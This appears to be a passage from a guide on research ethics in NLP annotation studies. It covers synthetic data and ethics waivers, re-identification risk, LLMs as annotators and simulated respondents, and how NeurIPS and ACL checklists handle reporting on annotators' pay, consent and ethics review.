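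The waiver is reasonable for researchers who receive only the finished file, because they never obtain anyone's private information. One careful review of the generator could then cover many later studies. But El Emam's reasons are mostly benefits, which do not show that nobody can be harmed. CHEO's own privacy assessments would be pointless if synthetic records carried no risk.

Nature's editorial on the waivers, *Synthetic data can benefit medical research* (2025), raises the concern that someone might identify the people whose records trained the generator. It also objects that independent researchers often do not check findings from synthetic data. One scientist it quotes suggests that researchers who have no real data to test against should at least publish their algorithm, parameters and assumptions. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard call unwarranted confidence in models trained on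 such data "synthetic trust".

The World Health Organization's guidance on ethics review, *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), warns that companies could use synthetic copies to share data in ways that privacy law would otherwise forbid. It reports disagreement about whether patients must consent before anyone generates synthetic data from their records. Some argue that the law may not require consent because the output is anonymous. Others reply that the generator learned from personal data and may not hide it completely. WHO wants researchers to use synthetic data to strengthen privacy, not to escape oversight. A fair version of the waiver would therefore apply only after a board had reviewed how the institution makes the data and tests them for leaks.

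### How synthetic records can point to real people

A generator can copy an unusual record almost exactly, or keep the rare combination of details that makes someone recognisable. If the example team trained one on its conversations, the output might include a midwife in a fishing town whose brother drove into a harbour wall. Moira's neighbours would still recognise her, even with the names changed. Partially synthetic data, which mix real and generated material, carry a higher risk of identifying people than fully synthetic data. WHO also doubts that anyone can fully anonymise voices or video.

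Making synthetic data less like the original protects people but makes the data less useful. WHO describes "intersectional hallucinations", combinations of traits that the generator invents. If synthetic chats linked heavy drinking with teenage users more often than the real chats did, a researcher would report a pattern that does not exist. A generator that never made such errors would reproduce the original data, so a team can't eliminate them without giving up privacy.

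*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) describes a privacy measure that divides the typical distance from a synthetic record to the nearest real one by the typical distance between neighbouring real records. A result below one suggests that the synthetic records are too close to the real ones. But the measure uses the median, so a single copy of Moira's conversation among 2,000 would hardly change it. The team should therefore also read the synthetic conversations that most resemble real ones.

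### The AgentDoxx interviews

AgentDoxx, the set of 822 fictional interviews that Wen and Li used to test re-identification, shows how invented text can involve real people. They started from r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people introduce themselves and answer questions. They followed the links in people's posts and had a model list each person's attributes from the linked pages. Another model then wrote an interview about AI at work for each person, using eight core questions based on Anthropic's real interviews. They told this model to hint at direct identifiers instead of stating them.

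Two more models flagged interviews that revealed too much or contradicted the sources, and the researchers reviewed those by hand. They removed all personal names. They kept a company's name if the speaker was an employee, but removed it if the speaker had founded the company. In the finished interviews, about 31% of the attributes appeared explicitly and another 22% indirectly.

The ethics board approved the project as exempt. The people had published their details themselves, so the information was probably not private under the American rules. They would still be data subjects in Europe, where personal data remains personal data after it is published.

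The interviews also carry a risk that ordinary leaks do not, because they can attribute invented opinions to real people. Thirty people judged a mix of 50 real and 50 synthetic interviews, with three judgments for each, and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. They mistook synthetic interviews for real ones in 105 of 150 judgments. If a synthetic interview had a real novelist admit that a chatbot drafts her chapters, most readers might well believe it.

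Wen and Li state that the answers in their fictional dialogues, which are based on real people, "are not statements made by those individuals". To prevent misuse, they withheld the transcripts and the list showing which person each one was based on. This was the right decision, because people could copy the transcripts without the paper's warning. A team that builds fictional dialogues around real people should handle those dialogues as it would real ones.

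### How well models label

The case for replacing annotators with models is now strong for some tasks. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science papers. They had 13 models label 100 texts per task and labelled the same texts themselves. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

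On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed most, their average agreement with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with them. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' average agreement was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Models and people also had difficulty with the same texts. On the seven tasks with higher agreement, models matched one researcher's label about 89% of the time when the other two agreed, and 66% when those two disagreed.

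The 165 crowdworkers who labelled some of the texts agreed with the researchers less than the models did. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that researchers have little reason to prefer careful human coders on quality alone. Making the instructions for one task clearer raised agreement among the three researchers from about 0.27 to 0.64.

However, the human benchmark was fairly low. The three coders had no training or practice round and could not discuss difficult cases, and Nakamura and colleagues say that a trained team would probably do better. Agreement between people and models also can't reveal mistakes that both make.

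Models can make large projects affordable too. Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent about €6,300 in staff time coding 41 papers by hand to check the language model that did the rest of their survey. At the same rate, coding all 1,603 surveyed papers by hand would have cost about €246,000.

Other tasks give weaker results. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) studied language that expresses evaluation and found agreement too low for either people or models to produce reliable training data. It recommends checking models separately for each task. One such check leaves out each human annotator in turn and tests whether the model matches the remaining people at least as well as the missing person did. Teams most need this test on tasks where people disagree a lot, but *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that it becomes unreliable there.

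### Whose judgments a model reproduces

When ratings depend on who gives them, a model's overall accuracy is not enough to show that it can replace human annotators. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with 971 annotators who had rated how polite, intimate or offensive texts were. With no instructions about identity, the models came closest to White and college-educated annotators. Models tuned to follow instructions matched White annotators more closely than Black annotators, and the average gap was equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point on a five-point scale.

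Telling a model to answer as a member of a minority group tended to make its ratings less like that group's. In one example, a Reddit comment complained about men making laws on women's bodies. Two of four women rated it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one called it very offensive. A model told to judge as a woman gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%, so its ratings reflected little of the women's disagreement.

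Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and checked the answers against ratings by at least 50 members of the group. A single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. This makes sense because each woman can only answer yes or no, so a few ratings give only a rough estimate of a percentage such as 60%.

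The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The toxicity test compared gender groups, and Occhipinti and colleagues also found almost no gap between men and women when they gave the models no profile. The models' match with people varied much more by race. Amin and colleagues accept that people remain necessary for rare or very specific groups, and when taking part matters in itself. They also needed more than 50 people per group to evaluate the models.

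Human annotation also loses minority views when a team keeps only the majority label, as *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) points out. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), people outside a targeted group rated content about Asian people as less toxic than group members did, and content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. A team that keeps the majority vote of three paid outsiders can't claim to have captured the group's views either.

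### Simulated participants

A simulated participant is a model that answers questions as a particular kind of person, such as a 52-year-old woman in Kenya. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that in one set of 57 surveys about personal-care products, simulated shoppers ranked the products with about 90% of the consistency that people show when they answer twice. The same paper describes weaker results on a European social survey, where the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was 0.52 when the model was given the country and about zero when it was not.

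A simulated survey can match a real survey's averages more easily than it can represent the individual people who took it. It might have the right share of weekly churchgoers and the right share of people who support legal abortion, but nobody who is in both groups. Kumagae and Kaneko tested for this with 100 questions from each of two American surveys. They measured the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one, and divided it by the distance to the nearest other real respondent. A score of 1 means that the simulation covers people as well as another human sample would.

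| Method | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Drawing each answer separately from the human percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| A statistical model that also links pairs of answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The last two methods used the real respondents' answers, so they show what is possible but can't be compared fairly with the others. Larger models and longer reasoning improved some scores, but no setting matched the statistical model. Kumagae and Kaneko conclude that these simulated populations are "not yet adequate substitutes" for human ones. The newest models in these studies date from spring 2026, and later ones may do better.

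Using more information about real people can improve a simulation. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites an earlier study whose simulations, which used two-hour interviews, reached 85% of the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers. The interviewees are research subjects in the ordinary sense, and they should know that a model will go on answering questions in their place.

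Simulations are useful for testing a questionnaire before giving it to people. They aren't yet enough on their own to show what people think, because their answers can be plausible but inaccurate. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) warns against confusing plausibility with accuracy.

### What a team gains and loses

Models can read threats and accounts of abuse without being distressed in the way annotators are, and researchers who use fewer annotators keep fewer records of people's platform codes, ages and countries. These benefits matter particularly for work such as sorting violent posts, which people did mainly because software did it badly.

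Annotators lose income when a model replaces them. If a model did all the example study's ratings, 40 people would lose $180 each, about six weeks' pay at the Nairobi labourer's minimum wage. A research team has no duty to buy ratings it doesn't need, and it shouldn't have people read abuse just to give them income. But replacing annotators to avoid paying a fair rate is different from replacing them to spare them harm, and a team should be honest about its reason.

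A study that uses a model to rate a chatbot also loses an outside check, because the model may share the chatbot's mistakes, especially if the same company trained both. If both treat it as safe for a heavy drinker to stop drinking at home, the chatbot will get a high score for dangerous advice. WHO adds that synthetic data can reduce contact between researchers and the communities they want to help, and suggests working with under-represented groups to collect more real data.

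### Choosing whether to use synthetic data

1. Write down what the study will claim. If the claim is about what people do or think, use synthetic data for preparation and real people for the evidence.
2. List every real person whose records, public details or answers will go into the model. If there are any, ask the ethics office and settle the legal basis before obtaining the material.
3. Check the output for copies of real records and for invented statements that readers could attribute to a real person.
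4. Have people label a random sample, with several people for each item. Include members of any group that the conclusions will cover.
5. Compare the model with people, and people with one another. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) sets out three possible decisions: trust the synthetic answers, correct them or walk away. If no human evidence exists for the particular question, walk away.
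6. Label synthetic material wherever it appears, including in the released files.

For the fourth step, Nakamura and colleagues suggest sending people the texts on which several models disagree, which is a good way to find unclear instructions. They also recommend a random sample, because the first method misses cases where all the models agree on a wrong answer.

### The example study with synthetic conversations

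If a model writes both sides of the 2,000 conversations, annotators will rate replies that the chatbot never gave, so the team should have the model play only the users and send its messages to the real chatbot. No human users are then involved, and the team can probably publish the text openly. The 40 annotators are still human subjects, because the team wants to compare their ratings by age and country.

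The finding would also change, because the study would show how the chatbot responds to users invented by a model. Those users might state their symptoms clearly in the first message, whereas Moira mentioned the shaking only after the chatbot asked. Invented conversations are therefore good for testing known dangers, such as unsafe advice to heavy drinkers, but poor for finding out how often real users encounter them.

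Generating new conversations from the 2,000 real ones would keep more of that realism. The team would still need to apply for ethics approval, because it would have to obtain the originals, and it would also need to search the output for recognisable people.

### The example study with synthetic ratings

If a model rates the real conversations, the users remain research subjects, and their text needs the same protection from the model's provider as during anonymisation. People should still rate a random sample of 200 conversations, with three ratings each. This costs $720 instead of $7,200 and, if 5% of the conversations are explicit, means annotators will rate such material about 30 times instead of 300.

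Suppose the model rates the chatbot's service as good in 78% of all 2,000 conversations. In the random 200, the model's figure is 79% and the human figure is 70%. The model's figure is 9 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 78 − 9 = 69%.

Even with the correction, a sample of 200 human ratings is less informative than 2,000. If the model and the people disagree on 15% of the conversations, the margin of error is about 5.3 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for the 200 human-rated conversations alone and 2.0 if people rated all 2,000. With only 5% disagreement, the margin would be about 3.5 points. The saving is therefore worthwhile if the team needs a rough overall score, but not if it needs a precise one.

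The team also could not compare annotators by country unless it paid for more human ratings. With 200 conversations and four countries, each country's annotators would supply about 150 ratings in total, enough to show only large differences. Asking the model to answer as a Kenyan would not solve this, because the team could not know whether its answers resembled those of Kenyans without asking some Kenyans.

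## Reporting the study and judging the report

Readers will know only what the example team reports about its annotators and users, whichever design it chooses. Conferences ask authors for these details through checklists, which reviewers read alongside the paper. The two checklists most likely to apply to an annotation study are those of NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main NLP conferences.

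### What the two checklists cover

| Subject | NeurIPS 2026 | ACL Responsible NLP checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Studies covered | "crowdsourcing experiments and research with human subjects" | Studies with "human annotators (e.g., crowdworkers)" or human participants |
| Instructions | Item 14: the full text, with screenshots if applicable | D1: the full text, including any warnings about risks |
| Recruitment | No question | D2: how the team recruited people |
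| Pay | Item 14: "details about compensation (if any)" | D2: what the team paid, and whether this is "adequate given the participants' demographic" |
| Consent | Item 13: only for people whose material goes into a newly released asset | D3: "whether and how consent was obtained" from the people whose data the team uses |
| Ethics review | Item 15: the risks, whether the team disclosed them, and whether it obtained IRB approval or an equivalent | D4: whether an ethics board approved the way the team collected its data, or found the work exempt |
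| Annotators' background | No question | D5: "basic demographic and geographic characteristics" |

The ACL questions cover more studies than the NeurIPS ones. For example, a team that pays three doctors by invoice to check a model's answers has not used crowdsourcing and probably has no human subjects, so it can skip items 14 and 15 at NeurIPS, but it would have to answer D1 to D5 at an ACL conference. The NeurIPS minimum-wage rule still applies to contract work.

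ACL Rolling Review also expects authors to report how much they paid annotators for each task, including bonuses, how they estimated the time a task would take, and why they consider the wage fair. The time estimate is the most useful request in either checklist, because a price per rating means little without it.

The ethics-review questions don't match the four outcomes a team can get from its ethics office. Question D4 groups approval and exemption together, and neither conference mentions a not-human-subjects determination. Authors therefore need to name the outcome instead of only answering "yes".

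NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review both accept "no" as a checklist answer if the authors justify it. NeurIPS requires a justification of one or two sentences after every answer, even "N/A", and rejects papers without review if they omit the checklist. ACL Rolling Review also rejects submissions without review if their answers systematically give neither a section reference nor a reason. A single vague answer will not lead to rejection under either rule, so a reviewer has to notice it.

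### When a reviewer flags a paper

Reviewers who suspect an ethical problem can flag the paper for a separate ethics review. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) list research with human subjects, privacy and consent among the possible reasons. The authors can reply to the ethics reviewers' comments. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the NeurIPS programme chairs can do so in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality. This arrangement was already in place when NeurIPS (2021) introduced its checklist. The conference can also investigate after publication, revoke a paper's published status and inform the authors' institutions.

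ACL conferences have a similar process. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) advise reviewers on which papers to flag. For the 2025 conference, ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* gave the chairs a target of sorting flagged papers within 48 hours and assigning two ethics reviewers to each where possible.

Ethics review depends on volunteers. Bender (2024), a linguist who co-chaired ethics review at the 2021 NAACL conference, reports that its committee had 41 people, compared with eight at EMNLP the year before. The NAACL committee reviewed every flagged paper "as an educational strategy". ACL says it is "sorely lacking" in people to do all the ethics reviewing it would like.

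Ethics reviewers can also make mistakes, and ACL Rolling Review publishes invented examples of poor reviews. In one, the reviewer objects that the authors paid less than £8.91 an hour, the British minimum wage at the time. That minimum does not apply worldwide, so the reviewer should have asked whether annotators received "a local living minimum wage". In another, the reviewer complains that the authors have not documented IRB approval, which is an American term. A better question is whether they worked with an ethics board. That question applies in much of the world, since *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) reports similar review systems in over 80 countries.

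### How much authors report

The audit that Kunilovskaya and colleagues published in June 2026 gives the best evidence of what authors disclose. They searched the titles and abstracts of ACL-venue papers from 2018 to 2025 for 34 phrases, such as "human evaluation", and found 1,995 candidates. They then used a language model to check the full papers for annotation, which it detected in 1,603 of them, and to fill in a 26-category form for each of 2,667 tasks.

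To check the model, 12 people coded 72 tasks from 41 papers by hand and settled their disagreements. The model matched the agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people coding separately matched each other (79.2%). It matched them 81.2% of the time on whether a paper mentioned pay, so the pay figures below are more reliable than those on who did the annotating.

| Detail given in the paper | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | All years |
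|---|---|---|---|
| How the team recruited annotators | 86.9% | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| Whether it paid them | 37.5% | 63.3% | 55.9% |
| An exact amount | 18.1% | 31.8% | 27.9% |
| Any training | 12.9% | 21.0% | 18.7% |
| Guidelines that others could reuse | 20.1% | 39.8% | 34.1% |
| Annotators' age | 0.8% | 7.3% | 5.4% |

Even the figures on pay reporting are generous. Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted a paper as reporting compensation if it said that the annotators were volunteers, or if its authors did the annotation themselves. They also accepted any sum as an exact amount, including five cents a task, although nobody can calculate an hourly rate from that. In the later period, 36.7% of tasks still came with no information on pay.

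The audit's figure of 86.5% for annotators' expertise calls for more caution because it includes 1,061 tasks that the model classified as needing no special knowledge, whether or not the paper described its annotators. Without those tasks, papers stated a level of expertise for about 47% of all tasks.

Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output reported less than papers that built datasets, particularly about recruitment, pay and training. The example study is an evaluation, so the team could follow common practice in its field and still leave out most of what a reviewer needs.

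### Did the 2022 checklist help?

Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task a score, the share of applicable details that the paper reported. If 12 details applied and the paper gave six, the score was 0.5. They then used an interrupted time series, a method that compares the trend before an event with the trend after it:

score = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *P* + *d* × *t* × *P*

Here *t* is the number of years from 2022, and *P* is 0 before 2022 and 1 from then on, so *c* measures any sudden jump and *d* any change in the slope. Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, moved up slightly in 2022, and then rose more slowly than before. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist brought a substantial immediate improvement.

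They offer two explanations. Averages may hide opposite trends in different kinds of study, and the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading. Authors may also have learned of such standards from the NeurIPS checklist a year earlier. The growing number of evaluation papers, which report less, does not fully explain the slowdown, because scores for dataset papers levelled off at about the same time. The checklist may still have helped to make reporting more uniform, since EMNLP papers started with high scores and those at ACL and NAACL started lower and caught up.

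The score is also a rough measure of the checklist's effect. It covers matters that questions D1 to D5 do not mention, such as training and the number of annotators. Reporting of pay and instructions, which the questions do mention, improved a great deal between the two periods. But reporting was already getting better, so this might have happened without the checklist. The conferences also adopted the checklist at different times, and four years on either side of 2022 are too few to show whether it caused the improvement.

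The audit as a whole has two further limits. First, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress, missing information does not show that a team failed to act. A team may have trained its annotators well and not mentioned it. Second, their keyword search favours papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, so reporting in other papers is probably worse. In a random sample of 3,000 papers from the same conferences, 36% contained annotation that the model could code, compared with about 80% of the papers found by keyword. Where the frequency of an answer clearly differed between the two samples, the gap averaged 5.2 percentage points, in no consistent direction.

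Of the 703 crowdsourcing papers from before 2021 that Shmueli and colleagues counted, 2% mentioned an ethics board. Conferences were then asking for something less specific. *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (2021) describes how NeurIPS 2020 and the 2021 NAACL and ACL conferences recommended a "broader impact" statement, in which authors reflect on the consequences of their work. The 2026 audit doesn't show how far the 2% figure has risen, because its 26 categories include neither ethics review nor consent. The improvement in reporting on pay may therefore not extend to these two questions, which are the closest to research ethics.

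### What a reviewer can conclude from three kinds of answer

*MedFabric* gives the fullest account, describing how its three annotators were recruited, their hourly pay, their consent and the decision not to seek ethics review. A reviewer can conclude that the annotators were paid and knew what they were joining.

The reviewer can't conclude that the team was right to skip review. Annotators who only check medical statements are probably not research subjects, but these three also served as a human baseline. They judged 120 pairs of statements without seeing the correct labels, and the researchers report their majority score, 53.3% where guessing would give about 50%, as evidence of how hard the task is for experts, which is a finding about the annotators themselves. An ethics office would probably have declared the study exempt because the researchers discarded the identifying details, so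 asking would have taken little effort. The researchers also call the same people both "expert clinicians" and "biomedically-trained annotators". The reviewer should ask which is correct, because a biomedical scientist may never have treated a patient.

An answer of "N/A" is much harder to interpret. For items 14 and 15, NeurIPS defines it to mean that a paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects, but the general instructions also allow it when information is "Not Available". In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), two medical students judged 100 questions written by a model, and two doctors judged facts that a model had extracted from medical conclusions. The paper describes the annotators' experience and how well they agreed. Another team with the same arrangement could truthfully answer "N/A" to both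 items, and a reviewer who read only its checklist would not learn that the study used four annotators or whether anyone paid them. When a paper's methods section mentions annotators, a bare "N/A" is a reason to ask about them, but it is not evidence of misconduct.

Some teams say the authors did the annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues state that their audit involved no experiments with "external human subjects", because "the authors and collaborators" coded the papers. They describe the 12 annotators as a group: two professors, two postdoctoral researchers, six doctoral students and two master's students, from five countries and all fluent in English. A reviewer can conclude that they understood the material.

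But the statement does not show whether the eight students could comfortably have refused, or what collaborators who were not authors received. The hours are also unclear. The professors spent about 10 hours in total, and the postdoctoral researchers, doctoral students and master's students "each contributed approximately 50 hours overall". If each person worked 50 hours, the estimated cost of €6,300 covers 510 hours at about €12 an hour, which is implausibly low for university staff. If each group did, it covers 160 hours at about €39. Authors who annotate also know what results they hope to find, so a reviewer should ask whether they could see which system had produced each item.

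### A model statement for the example study

The example team can answer most of the questions in eleven sentences. The table sets out what each one lets a reader check.

| Sentence | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| We recruited 40 adults in India, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States through Prolific, from 100 who took a qualifying test. | Who did the work and how selective the team was |
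| Our university's ethics office determined that the study was exempt, under 45 CFR 46.104(d)(2) for the annotators and (d)(4) for the chatbot's users. | That the office considered both groups, and that this was an exemption and not an approval |
| We paid $1.20 a rating, which took six minutes on average, and $4 for the 20-minute test, whether or not people passed. | The hourly rate, $12 |
| Where the legal minimum wage was higher, as in Britain, we paid the difference. | That nobody earned less than the local minimum |
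| We paid for all completed ratings, including those we left out of the analysis. | That the team did not save money through rejections |
| Before the test, annotators agreed to a notice about the purpose, the content, the data we would record and what we would publish (Appendix A). | What the annotators consented to |
| About 5 in 100 conversations described suicide, abuse or sexual violence; 20 volunteers rated these, at most two a day, and anyone could skip any conversation at full pay. | The risk and what the team did about it |
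| We recorded annotators' age and country because we compare ratings by both, and we kept no other details of their background. | Why the paper reports so little about them |
| A company gave us the conversations, one per user and without account details; the users did not consent to this study. | Where the text came from, and the lack of consent |
| We removed names and other identifying details before annotators read the conversations, and we never contacted the users. | Whether the study meets the conditions of its exemption |
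| We release the ratings, instructions and code, and 50 conversations without personal content; approved researchers can apply for others that passed a re-identification test. | What is public and why the rest is not |

When the team writes down the hourly rate, it finds a mistake in its plan. The British minimum wage is about $17 an hour, so a flat $12 would break the NeurIPS rule for every annotator in Britain. If ten of the 40 live there, a bonus of $0.50 on each of their 1,500 ratings would cost $750. The team also has to check the rate for annotators in American states with higher minimums. ACL Rolling Review advises authors to look at the checklist early because doing so is likely to improve how they do the research, and here it would have changed the budget before anyone started work.

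A team will be most tempted to leave out the sentence about the users' consent. But question D3 is whether the authors *discussed* consent, so the team can answer "yes" and point to a sentence admitting that there was none. A reviewer who reads only the "yes" would wrongly think the users had consented.

Reporting more about the annotators can make them easier to identify. As an example of comprehensive reporting, Kunilovskaya and colleagues reprint passages from a 2023 study of online attacks by Haber and colleagues, who had hired 14 annotators. The passages give the annotators' nationalities, ages, genders, languages and ethnicities, and four of the ethnicities belonged to only one person each. Someone who knew the group could probably recognise those four people. Kunilovskaya and colleagues themselves warn against pressing authors to collect sensitive details that a study doesn't need.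 The example team reports two regions and two age bands, which gives readers less information but protects the annotators better.

The methods section still has to cover what the statement leaves out, including the annotators' training and command of English, how often they agreed, and how the team handled disagreements. If a model rated any conversations, the team should also give its exact version and the instructions it received. Both conferences review papers anonymously, so the team must leave out the university's name until the paper is accepted.

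### Do checklists reward form over conduct?

Reviewers may favour a team that underpays its annotators but writes a careful statement over one that pays well but forgets to mention it. This objection is serious, and some of the evidence supports it. The audit found no clear jump in reporting after 2022, and better reporting would not prove that annotators were treated better. For example, the University of Zurich researchers who experimented on Reddit users could have truthfully written that they had consulted an ethics committee.

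*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a NeurIPS 2024 experiment in which a language model helped authors review their checklist answers. Such a tool can compare an answer with the paper, but it can't find out what the annotators received, and it may help a careless team write a convincing statement.

The objection is weaker as an argument for abolishing checklists. An annotator who earned $7 an hour can contradict a published claim of $12, but has nothing to contradict if the paper never mentions pay. A false claim also gives a conference grounds to act, and NeurIPS can revoke a paper's published status. Checklists also prompt authors to consider questions they might not have thought of. Authors had to complete one to appear at NAACL 2022, according to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*.

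Reviewers should treat a completed checklist as a set of claims, and conferences should ask for claims that outsiders can test. The average time per task, the number of unpaid rejections and the text of the consent notice are all harder to fake convincingly than "we paid fairly". Conferences could also request the ethics letters and payment totals for a small random sample of accepted papers. If one paper in ten misreported its pay, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one that did. Volunteers could handle a sample of that size, and authors could leave platform codes out of the totals so that the check would not expose the annotators.
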